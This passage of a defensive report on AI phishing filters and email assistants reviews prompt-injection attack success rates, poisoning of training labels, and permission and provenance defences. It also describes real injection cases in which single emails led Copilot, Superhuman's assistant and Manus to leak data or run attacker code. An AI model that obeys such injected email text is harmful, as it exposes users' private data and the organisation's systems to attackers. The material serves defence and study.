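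| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks selected from public contests | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% |

The Claude figures are for the model with extended reasoning and without Anthropic's other safeguards. For the contest attacks, OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

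These rates are far below those for Gemini 2.5, and progress within 2026 was fast. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 1 of 14 scenarios after 200 attempts, although Anthropic may have changed the test between the two evaluations.

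Repeated attempts make an attacker much more likely to succeed. Only 0.56% of the coding attacks on Opus 5 worked, but at least one worked in about a third of the scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of working, at least one would have worked in about two thirds of the scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weakest.

The coding test may also be easier than it looks, because Anthropic developed the attacker on earlier models and then used it on Opus 5. Shi and colleagues' 18% shows how misleading transferred attacks can be. In the adaptive tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon failed in about a third of tasks after up to 320 attempts, compared with 2.3% in Gray Swan's tracker.

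These percentages can't be used to rank the developers because the companies tested with different sets of attacks. In the contest tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time with Anthropic's set and 27.0% with OpenAI's. Results also vary by task. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on coding, slightly less often than attacks on Opus 5, but in 29.7% of attempts in the browser.

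Test results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 can be used to roughly check whether training against one attacker protects against others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results for indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic tested the same models on attacks that people wrote for the contest.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, per attempt | Contest attacks, within 15 attempts |
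|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

The order is reversed, with Luna doing best in OpenAI's tests and worst against the contest attacks. The tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so the attacks may not explain the whole reversal. But a buyer who relied only on OpenAI's figures would have chosen the model most vulnerable to the human attacks. TechRepublic also cautions that such percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

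All these tests measure whether a model obeys injected instructions. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, but an automated search in *Same Attack, Different Judge* changed the model's verdict on 13 to 20 of 50 phishing emails. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the search could make many attempts per email. Still, a high score for resisting injected instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will judge a deceptive email correctly.

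### Training a phishing classifier

A classifier trained only to detect phishing has no general instructions for an attacker to override, but it can rely too heavily on the wording of its training data. Liu and Stirewalt tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, using about 82,000 labelled emails and DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a classifier. Their attacker could change an email's text but couldn't see inside the model.

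| Change to the phishing emails | Detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Harmless words added at the end | 99.0% |
| Harmless words added at the beginning | 95.9% |
| Rewritten by an LLM in polished, professional language | 88.0% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 phishing messages a day, rewriting all of them would raise the number missed from 3 to 120. Liu and Stirewalt conclude that such classifiers rely more on typical phishing words than on an understanding of intent. Their poster doesn't report how many emails they rewrote or how the classifier handled legitimate mail in the same polished style.

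The obvious remedy is to add rewritten phishing emails to the training data, but Liu and Stirewalt list such adversarial training only as future work. It could also teach the classifier to recognise LLM writing instead of phishing, if the phishing examples come from an LLM and the legitimate ones from people. The classifier would then flag legitimate emails that employees had polished with an assistant. The developer should therefore also train it on legitimate emails rewritten by the same LLM and still labelled "legitimate".

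Generated phishing emails can also be too easy to detect. In *Prompt Engineering for Detecting Phishing*, Young, Larson and Thornton used one LLM to write emails around known phishing and legitimate links and another to classify them. They instructed the first model to write professional, coherent text in legitimate emails and to use tactics such as fear, greed or urgency in phishing ones. A detector could do well on this data by recognising that difference, but it would learn little about detecting a phishing email that calmly asks the recipient to review an invoice.

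Adversarial training requires rewarding the generator for misleading the detector and changing the detector's weights. Young and colleagues call their framework adversarial, but the system they describe does neither. It improves the detector by automatically rewriting its prompt.

To find out whether retraining helps, a developer has to test the model on kinds of attack left out of its training data. For example, the developer could train on emails rewritten by one LLM, then test on another LLM's rewrites, padded emails and false pretexts. Similarly, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to harmful requests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had contributed nothing to the training data. A filter's developer would also need to compare false positives before and after retraining.

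### Who can retrain, and on what data

An organisation that buys a filter usually can't retrain the model inside it. If the filter runs on a closed model, even the vendor may have little control over how that model learned to treat instructions. The vendor can still train a smaller classifier to work alongside the closed model. Buyers can ask for results from tests in which attackers adapt to the defence, and use them to choose a product.

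Operators can retrain open models because they have access to the weights, but many of these models start out less resistant to manipulation. In Gray Swan's tracker, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An operator who chose one of these models in order to retrain it would have much more work to do.

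An organisation's real mail is the best training data because it shows how its suppliers write and which odd requests are normal. It is also the most sensitive, since it contains contracts, salaries and medical details. A model that generates text can memorise rare passages and later repeat them. The risk is smaller with a classifier that returns only a verdict, though someone still has to store and label the messages. Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by using invented conversations and invented private data. But a filter's results on invented mail may not carry over to real mail, as *LLMail-Inject* found.

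Labels can also be wrong, and an attacker can falsify them. Many filters learn from users who report phishing or mark a blocked message as safe. Suppose a filter retrains on 10,000 such labels, and 500 of them (5%) come from an attacker who uses 50 accounts to mark 10 phishing messages each as safe. If all 500 messages use the phrase "supplier portal review", and only 20 other messages contain it, then at least 96% of the labels for that phrase will be "safe". The classifier could learn to treat the phrase as a sign that a message is safe while its overall accuracy barely changes.

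The developer can limit how many labels each account contributes, check groups of similar reports by hand, and test every new version on mail that analysts have labelled independently. Labels from a model, such as Cloudflare's LLM, need the same checks.

An attacker can claim that a phishing email is part of a training exercise, and labels applied in good faith can teach a classifier to accept that claim. When a security team sends its staff a simulated phishing email, someone may label it "legitimate" because it came from a colleague. A classifier trained on enough of these emails could learn that phishing-like text is safe if it mentions an exercise. The team should keep its simulations out of the training data and deliver them under a rule that checks the sending server rather than the email's wording.

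## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training makes a model harder to mislead, but attackers will still sometimes succeed. The damage then depends on what the model has permission to do. If the invoice email misleads a model that can only add warnings, the clerk receives, without a warning, an email that no other check had stopped. If it misleads a model that can read the clerk's files and send mail, the attacker may get the files too.

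Permissions are also one of the few things most organisations can control. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) notes that teams building on hosted models "cannot change what the model believes, only what it is permitted to do".

### Four permission designs

Suppose 100 phishing messages arrive. The filter's other layers, such as reputation checks and sandboxes, stop 90 of them, and the model stops 8 of the remaining 10. The table compares four designs.

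| Design | Stopped when the model works | Stopped when an attacker fully misleads the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model can only add suspicion | 98 | 90 |
| The model can also release quarantined mail | Up to 98 | As few as 0 |
| The model alone decides | 8, plus those of the other 90 that it recognises | 0 |
| The model can also send mail and use other tools | Depends on its power over verdicts | Depends on its power over verdicts, but the attacker can also misuse the tools |

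In the first design, which Cisco uses, misleading the model removes only the model's contribution. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent is closer to the second design because it can close an alert a user has raised.

Attackers rarely mislead a model every time. If an attack works on a share k of phishing messages, the first design stops 90 + 8(1 − k) messages and the second stops 98(1 − k). These formulas assume that the attack works equally often on all messages and that the second design releases no phishing without an attack.

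| Share of messages on which the attack works | Model can only add suspicion | Model can also release mail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 98 |
| 20% | 96.4 | 78.4 |
| 40% | 94.8 | 58.8 |
| 100% | 90 | 0 |

The 40% row is realistic for a persistent attacker, since it matches the highest result of the automated search against GPT-6 Astra.

A drawback of the first design is that the model can add false positives but can't correct those of the other layers. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them phishing, the other layers would stop 900 phishing messages. Suppose they also quarantine 99 legitimate ones, and a model with permission to release mail would correctly free 80 of those. If a missed phishing message does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, freeing 80 legitimate messages does as much good as stopping 4 phishing messages. The permission therefore does more harm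 than good if the model releases more than 4 of the 900 phishing messages a day, or about 0.4%.

An organisation can also limit the model's power to release mail. If 60 of the 90 messages that the other layers stopped contained known malware or a link on a threat feed, code could prevent the model from releasing those. A fully misled model could then release only the other 30. Alternatively, the model could recommend messages for release and a person could make the decision. This protects the organisation only as far as that person's judgement is reliable.

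Even when the model judges a message suspicious, its verdict should affect only that message. If the model can block a sender's whole domain, an attacker might write an email that leads it to block a real supplier.

### Matching privileges to the sender

The NCSC's David C doubts that developers can ever make an LLM immune to confusion. He says that if an attacker can make a model use a tool, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to that tool. He therefore recommends safeguards that limit the system's actions without relying on an LLM. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

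A stranger can send the organisation an email but can't release it from quarantine, read the clerk's other mail or change a supplier's bank details. Under this rule, a model that reads the stranger's email shouldn't be able to do those things either. Only the first of the four designs follows the rule.

The rule is harder to apply to a mailbox assistant, because its user wants it to act on what other people have written. If it lost permission to send mail whenever it opened an outside message, it couldn't answer a customer's question. Developers can partly solve this by dividing the work.

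In isolated processing, one model reads the email but has no tools and no access to other messages. It passes its result to a separate program, which carries out the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two controls that fit this arrangement. A gateway outside the model enforces a list of allowed tools for each task, and a later step can run under a separately authorised identity after a review. In an email filter, the model's account might be allowed to read one message and write one label, while only a different account could release mail.

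The separation fails if the first model can pass the attacker's words to the second. The developer can prevent this by restricting the first model's output to fixed fields. For example, the model might return one of 3 verdicts, one of 10 categories and a whole-number risk score from 0 to 10. That allows 330 possible answers, so each answer carries less than 9 bits, about as much as one character of text. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer but couldn't use it to send an instruction or a password. Any written explanation should go to an analyst and stay out of other models' input.

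### Copilot, which could read but not send

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." This is true, but a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that an assistant can leak data even if it lacks permission to send mail.

Copilot answers questions using an organisation's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make it reveal internal information, a flaw they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

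According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot could read the user's emails and any files the user could open, though it couldn't send email by itself. But the program that displayed its answers automatically loaded some content from the web, and the request for that content could carry private data to the attacker. Several safeguards failed, including a prompt injection classifier, a filter on links in answers and a list of approved web domains.

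Copilot's access controls limited the damage. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, each employee's Copilot could reach only the data available to that employee, though this could include sensitive material. The attacker might therefore have learned much more from a finance director's Copilot than from the accounts clerk's.

Goldman (2025), reporting for Fortune, called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

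Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but more problems appeared in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to do anything. It published an advisory on June 11 and said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it worked on a live product, but they report no evidence that criminals used it.

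In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that could expose information. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw as a form of command injection and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and knew of no exploitation. It doesn't specify whether an email could trigger the flaw.

### Blocking the ways out

Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that make such data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. A mailbox assistant needs access to private data to be useful and can't avoid exposure to malicious content, so the developer has most control over whether it can send data out.

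The simplest measure is to stop answers from loading anything from outside the organisation. A list of approved domains is less restrictive, but it protects the data only if attackers can't receive data through those domains. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the email product Superhuman through which a malicious email could make Superhuman's assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial and medical ones, to an attacker's Google form. This was possible because Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosted forms. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

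Restrictions on what the user's program loads also don't stop an agent that contacts websites from the vendor's servers. The Record reported that the security company Radware told OpenAI about a flaw of this kind in one of its agents in June 2025. The data theft would have taken place entirely on OpenAI's servers, and the victim would have seen nothing. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and Radware had seen no attacks using it. An organisation therefore has to find out where outgoing requests start and block them there.

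### Google's safeguards around Gemini

Google combines several of these controls in Gemini. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes five safeguards in addition to the model's training.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Look for malicious instructions in emails and files, then remove the affected content or block the whole response |
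| Security reminders | Surround the content with instructions to do the user's task and ignore commands in the content |
| Link and image controls | Refuse to display external images and remove links that Google considers suspicious |
| User confirmation | Ask the user before certain risky actions |
| Notices | Tell the user when a safeguard has stopped an attack |

The first two defences depend on a model recognising or resisting the attack. The ban on external images applies whether or not the model detects the attack, and Google says this means the EchoLeak method of stealing data does not work on Gemini. Google's check on links is less certain because it relies partly on the company's Safe Browsing service, which may not list a new domain yet.

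Google illustrates confirmation with a user who asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's calendar events. Gemini finds three, displays their details and waits for the user to approve. The details let the user spot a mistake. If a misled assistant tried to forward a file, a confirmation box that displayed only the assistant's description could also be misleading, so ordinary code should display the actual recipient and file name.

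Human confirmation suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as changing a supplier's bank details. It would be impractical for ordinary verdicts in a filter that processes 100,000 messages a day, because nobody could approve them all.

Google's post gives no figures for how well the safeguards work. The closest evidence comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who ran a test with Google's other defences switched on. A few attacks still succeeded, but the test doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

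### Manus and a warning that came too late

Manus is an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail and other services. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported that the security company Salt Labs had found a flaw in it. Manus had permission to read a user's mail and could also run code on a server. An email could make it run code written by an attacker.

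The researchers' test showed that an outsider could use an email to run code in the environment where the agent worked, though they ran only a simple command and TechRadar mentions no theft of customer data. Manus detected the attack and warned the user only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to run code, so removing that ability would have prevented this attack even if nothing detected it. If the agent needs to run code for other tasks, the developer can confine that code to an isolated machine with no passwords, mailbox access or internet connection. Salt Labs concluded that checks on prompts and model behaviour are "necessary but not sufficient", and that security must also cover what the agent does with its tools.

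Some recent models can protect secrets even without such limits. Willison (2026) reports a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to make an email assistant leak secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, with a short list of security rules in its prompt. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one set of rules. Grid the Grey's *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics* describes a test on the same platform in which Varonis used the kind of deception that works on people to obtain passwords and customer records from agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Even a configuration that warned the agent about phishing didn't fully prevent the leaks.

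### Controlling actions by the source of their data

Many assistants need to act on what they read, so researchers have looked for ways to allow this without giving every sender the same influence. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes one approach, provenance tracking, in which the system labels text by its source instead of judging its content, then prevents untrusted text from triggering a sensitive action such as sending mail. An early example is CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and records each value's source.

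Strict versions of this approach block useful work. If a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the amount and account number come from outside. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, try to solve this by choosing different rules for each task. Their system works as follows:

1. In advance, the developer lists every tool that can change something or send data out, and marks the risky details of each action, such as the recipient of a payment.
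2. When a request arrives, an LLM reads only the request and other trusted information, and chooses which sources may supply each marked detail.
3. While the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of everything it reads.
4. Before the agent uses a listed tool, code checks every marked detail and blocks the action if any of them fails.

If x_p is the proposed value of a marked detail p, the code allows the action only when

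x_p ∈ A_p for every p

where A_p is the set of values allowed by the rule for p. In the rules that depend on origin, these are values that appear in full in an accepted source. The sources can be the user's request, a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or the user's own protected records.

Suppose the clerk asks an assistant to pay a named supplier's latest invoice. A rule that accepts account numbers only from that supplier's authenticated email should block one sent from a lookalike domain, provided the system knows the supplier's real domain. But it would accept one from an attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. A stricter rule could accept account numbers only from the clerk's request or the organisation's payment records, but it would also block payment when the supplier has really changed banks.

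Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written can't end up in a detail protected by an origin rule. Rewording the attack doesn't change this, because the final check doesn't depend on an LLM. The proof assumes that sender authentication works and that attackers can't alter the protected records. An LLM still chooses the rules and could choose one that is too loose, but the attacker's message can't influence that choice.

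ROPE reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% with no defence to 0.3% on AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limits | 46.7% |
| ROPE | Checks the source of risky details | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a sequence expected from the request | 18.3% |
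| PFI | Restricts how untrusted data can affect tools | 15.0% |
| Progent | Creates rules for tool use from the request | 6.7% |

ROPE stopped the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks it could complete undefended, while Progent stopped it from completing about 86%. These are the researchers' own results on an old, small model that failed more than half the tasks even without a defence. Across four models, ROPE kept attack success at 0.2–0.3%, and the defended agents completed at most 84% as many tasks as the undefended ones.

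*AgentSentry* (2026) found a similar trade-off on another set of agent tasks. Attacks on three undefended models had average success rates of 26% to 39%. Conservative defences, such as filtering, reduced those rates but made the agents less reliable at completing their work. *CausalArmor* (2026) notes that defences which clean every input also slow agents down when there is no attack. It proposes checking only when the agent is about to take a privileged action. The system removes parts of the input one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to the decision, then cleans an untrusted part only if it had more influence than the user's request. The paper reports that this matched the security of more aggressive defences while preserving usefulness and speed.

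### Wrong verdicts that break no rule

None of these limits can make a verdict correct. The checks on an agent's actions compare what it does with what its user asked for. *PlanGuard* (2026), which makes this comparison, assumes that outside content should not normally influence the agent's decisions. That assumption can't hold for a filter, because it has to judge the email itself. If the training-exercise claim leads the model to answer "safe", it has used no forbidden tool and has returned a permitted value.

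PlanGuard addresses only unauthorised actions, not misleading text. Ma and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply, which need no tools. ReversingLabs describes the laboratory test in which Forcepoint used hidden text to change an AI summary of an email, with nothing to warn the reader. An assistant with permission only to write summaries could still tell the clerk that the fake invoice was urgent and genuine.

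Even the most restricted of the four designs lets through the 8 in every 100 phishing messages that only the model would have stopped. In the example with 1,000 phishing messages a day, that puts 80 more in people's inboxes each day. The clerk can then enter a password on the fake login page even if the model takes no action.

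## What human review can and cannot catch

Many organisations expect people to catch the phishing that a misled model lets through. Analysts can check messages the filter is uncertain about, recipients can report suspicious mail, and staff can refuse to approve a payment or account change. These groups see different errors because they work at different stages of the process.

| Kind of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
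|---|---|---|
| Analysts checking uncertain verdicts | Borderline phishing, and legitimate mail that the filter has held | Phishing that the filter confidently judged safe |
| Recipients reporting messages | Delivered phishing that looks wrong to the recipient | Phishing that convinces the recipient, and legitimate mail that never arrived |
| Staff approving payments or account changes | Fraudulent requests, whatever the filter's verdict | Stolen passwords, malware and leaked data |

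If the training-exercise claim leads the model to judge the invoice email safe with high confidence, the filter delivers it and no analyst sees it, because analysts review only uncertain cases. The clerk might report it. If the clerk tries to pay the invoice instead, the person who approves payments could stop the fraud. But payment approval can't stop the clerk from entering a password on the fake login page.

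A consultant quoted by IT Brew recommends user reporting and using risk scores to send highly suspicious emails to human reviewers. Risk scores leave the same gap, because an email that has misled the scoring model won't get a high score, so it won't reach a reviewer that way.

### What analysts have time to check

If the organisation in the earlier example sends 1% of its 100,000 daily messages to analysts, and each message takes three minutes, the work takes

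100,000 × 0.01 × 3 minutes = 3,000 minutes

or 50 hours a day. If each analyst can review mail for six hours a day, the organisation needs nine of them on duty every day.

Three minutes per email is a realistic allowance for human review. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) timed security analysts as they judged emails that users had reported. Analysts working without AI took about 2.3 minutes per email, even with screenshots and link scans prepared in advance. (The paper labels some of these times as seconds, but the figures are consistent only as minutes.) At that speed, 1,000 messages would still take about 38 hours.

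The organisation has to choose which messages analysts see. The easiest method is to send them the messages the model is least confident about, since the filter already has a score. This finds ambiguous messages, but an attacker who makes the model confidently wrong also keeps the message away from analysts.

Selecting messages for human review when the filter's layers disagree works better against the invoice email. The model classifies that email as safe, but the domain lookup shows a week-old domain that differs by one letter from a supplier's, which is a good reason for a person to look. However, the layers may all agree if the attacker writes from the supplier's real mailbox.

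Selecting messages for review by possible loss would show an analyst every message that the filter recognises as asking for a payment or giving new bank details, even if every layer approved it. This method misses attacks that begin with a minor request, such as a request to review meeting notes that leads to a fake login page.

Random selection can pick any message for review, but it rarely finds phishing. With 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the filter in the example delivers about 98,950 messages a day, 50 of them phishing. Reviewing a random 1,000 of those each day would take 50 hours of work, and the sample would contain, on average, one phishing message every two days. Random selection is useful mainly for estimating how much phishing gets through.

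A team could combine these methods, spending most of its review time on disagreements and large possible losses and a little on random checks. This ranking is based on how the methods work rather than on a trial, so the team should record how many phishing messages each method finds per hour of review.

### When people follow a wrong verdict

An analyst who sees a dangerous message may still approve it if the AI has already called it safe. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested this with the company's Phishing Triage Agent and 167 outside analysts. He randomly assigned them to three groups:

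- 52 worked without AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, and their pay depended on speed and accuracy. The agent had made no errors on the original 93 emails, so Bono created errors by reversing its verdict on some of them and attaching a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue contained one phishing email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one legitimate email with a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts agreed with the agent.

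| Agent's verdict | Analysts without AI | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |

The false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the phishing email from 17% (about 9 of 52) to 46% (26 of 56). The "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also spent about 50% more time on phishing emails than those without AI, so they seem to have investigated further when the verdict was "malicious" and moved on when it was "not malicious". That was sensible, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were correct 95% of the time.

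*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* treats a model that decides alone as more dangerous than one that advises a person. Bono's results suggest that the person adds much less protection once the model has called a message safe.

Bad advice can also mislead recipients. For *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) asked 489 people to judge emails with and without guidance. One group received generic tips, another accurate advice about the particular email, and a third similar advice with occasional errors. Specific advice helped more than generic tips, but the errors could make people less accurate. Saka warns in *Phishing User Guidance*, a summary of the study, that wrong advice can do more harm than good.

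In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) compared 140 people who had a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with 155 who had none. Everyone judged the same four emails, two of which the model classified wrongly. One was a fake offer of remote work, which the model classified as legitimate partly because of its professional tone. The researchers conclude that the chatbot may not help knowledgeable, confident users, and that people tend to let it decide for them. The study used only four emails and an old model, so it can't show how people would do with a more accurate assistant.

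Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a randomised experiment outside phishing, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that any of three explanation styles helped people judge when to rely on AI advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports more favourable results but notes that most earlier studies had found no benefit unless something forced people to engage with the task.

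With email, the attacker can also influence the explanation. If the model's verdict relies on the training-exercise claim, its explanation will probably repeat that claim, and the analyst will read the attacker's pretext as the tool's own finding. The explanation can also discount useful evidence. In one of Bono's examples, a newsletter came from a new sender and a domain of unknown reputation, and the agent's explanation was that these facts alone don't indicate malice. That was correct for the newsletter, but the same reasoning would also clear the invoice email.

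### What happens to reported mail

People find phishing that the filter has confidently passed mainly through user reports, but most recipients don't report it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Recipients clicked the link in 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%.

Even a low reporting rate can expose a large campaign. If each recipient independently has a 5.6% chance of reporting an email, the chance of at least one report from 50 recipients is 1 − 0.944⁵⁰, or about 94%. If the email goes to only one accounts clerk, the chance is only 5.6%. Reporting therefore works much better against bulk phishing than against targeted invoice fraud.

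The speed of reporting also matters. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 simulated emails, the first report came before the first click. In those cases it typically came about half an hour earlier, so the organisation would have to remove the other copies quickly, probably with an automated system.

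Most reported emails are harmless. In Bono's random sample of reports from Microsoft staff, about 12% were phishing, so an analyst would read more than seven harmless emails for each phishing one. Microsoft's agent reduces this work by closing the reports it classifies as harmless. Bono estimates that analysts using it this way find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, and attributes 83% of the gain to the reports they no longer read.

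He also explains that the 77% improvement in accuracy that Microsoft advertises refers to the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 for analysts without AI to 0.93 with the agent. However, these are a vendor's results, calculated on the assumption that the agent makes no errors. It made none on a sample with only 11 phishing emails, but an agent with a true recall of 76% would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11.

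Bono writes that the agent's precision and recall were about 80% in Microsoft's larger internal samples. At that recall, an organisation with 1,000 reports a week, 119 of them phishing, would have about 24 phishing reports closed each week without an analyst seeing them. Analysts then miss some of the phishing in the reports that remain. With the agent at 80%, average recall for the whole process was 70%, against 79% for analysts without AI.

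The difference in recall wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to establish Bono's conclusion that the agent raises productivity without reducing protection. The trial also included no attacks on the agent, and such attacks could reduce recall to well below 80%.

Evidence on fatigue is mostly indirect. Bono's analysts worked for about an hour, so his trial can't show how they would perform at the end of a shift. Morales Flores and colleagues cite an experiment in which a time limit cut people's accuracy at detecting spam to nearly 50%. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which multitasking severely impaired detection. According to SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions*, people also become sceptical of a tool that repeatedly flags harmless messages. Professional analysts may cope better than ordinary users, but they have plenty of reason to hurry when they spend all day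 reading mostly harmless messages.

### How much training helps recipients

Organisations often train recipients to spot phishing, either with an annual course or by sending simulated phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Controlled studies have found little benefit from either.

Rozema and Davis ran a randomised study at a US financial technology company. Of 12,511 employees, 6,023 watched training videos, 6,026 watched the videos and did interactive exercises, and 462 received no training until the study had ended. Each person then received one simulated phishing email.

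| Group | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos and exercises | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the untrained group was small because the company required most employees to train on schedule. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference in click rates runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of training to 3.5 points against it, so training could still have a small benefit.

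Training may also have helped with the most convincing emails. Its estimated effect on clicks was 9 to 10 points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Another study would need to confirm the effect, because only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email. An earlier result also calls for caution. Rozema and Davis (2025) announced in a poster, based on about 4,000 employees, that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, but that benefit didn't appear in the full study.

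A larger trial did find a small benefit from lessons that appear after a click. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation through ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Trained employees failed about 2 percentage points less often than the control group. Dameff (2025), in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, puts the difference at 1.7 points. If 50 phishing messages a day reach one recipient each, a reduction of 1.7 points prevents slightly less than one click a day.

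Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently people had completed the annual course and whether they clicked on phishing links. More than half of the lessons ended within 10 seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Earlier trials had similar results. Ho and colleagues describe one by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference, and a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a later study, Lain and colleagues found a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well, so a reminder may help as much as the training itself.

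Training companies report much larger effects. *Security training cuts phishing risk by 86% globally in a year* (Harme, 2025) covers an analysis of 67.7 million simulations by the training vendor KnowBe4. A fall in clicks over time doesn't by itself show that training worked, because click rates depend heavily on how difficult the emails are. In Rozema and Davis's study, 15.0% of people clicked on hard emails and 7.0% on easy ones, so a company could halve its click rate just by sending easier simulations.

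### Keeping reviewers independent of the model

Review helps most when the reviewer's errors differ from the model's. One way to encourage this is to show the analyst the evidence before the model's explanation. For the invoice email, the screen could first show a picture of the message as the clerk would see it, the link's real destination, the domain's age, the lack of earlier correspondence and any hidden text the filter removed.

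The evidence for this order is only indirect. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to trust it more. This is a correlation, so people who already distrusted the AI may have checked the evidence more often.

The system can also hide the model's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own, but that isn't enough if the analyst can then freely change their answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time. That task wasn't phishing either, but the result suggests that the system should save the first judgement and send disagreements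 to a second analyst who sees neither answer.

Bono instead argues from his trial that there is little benefit in showing analysts emails with a "not malicious" verdict, since they tend to agree with it. But analysts who didn't see the verdict caught 83% of the phishing emails he had falsely labeled "not malicious". That result supports showing analysts some of the emails with this verdict, but without telling them the verdict.

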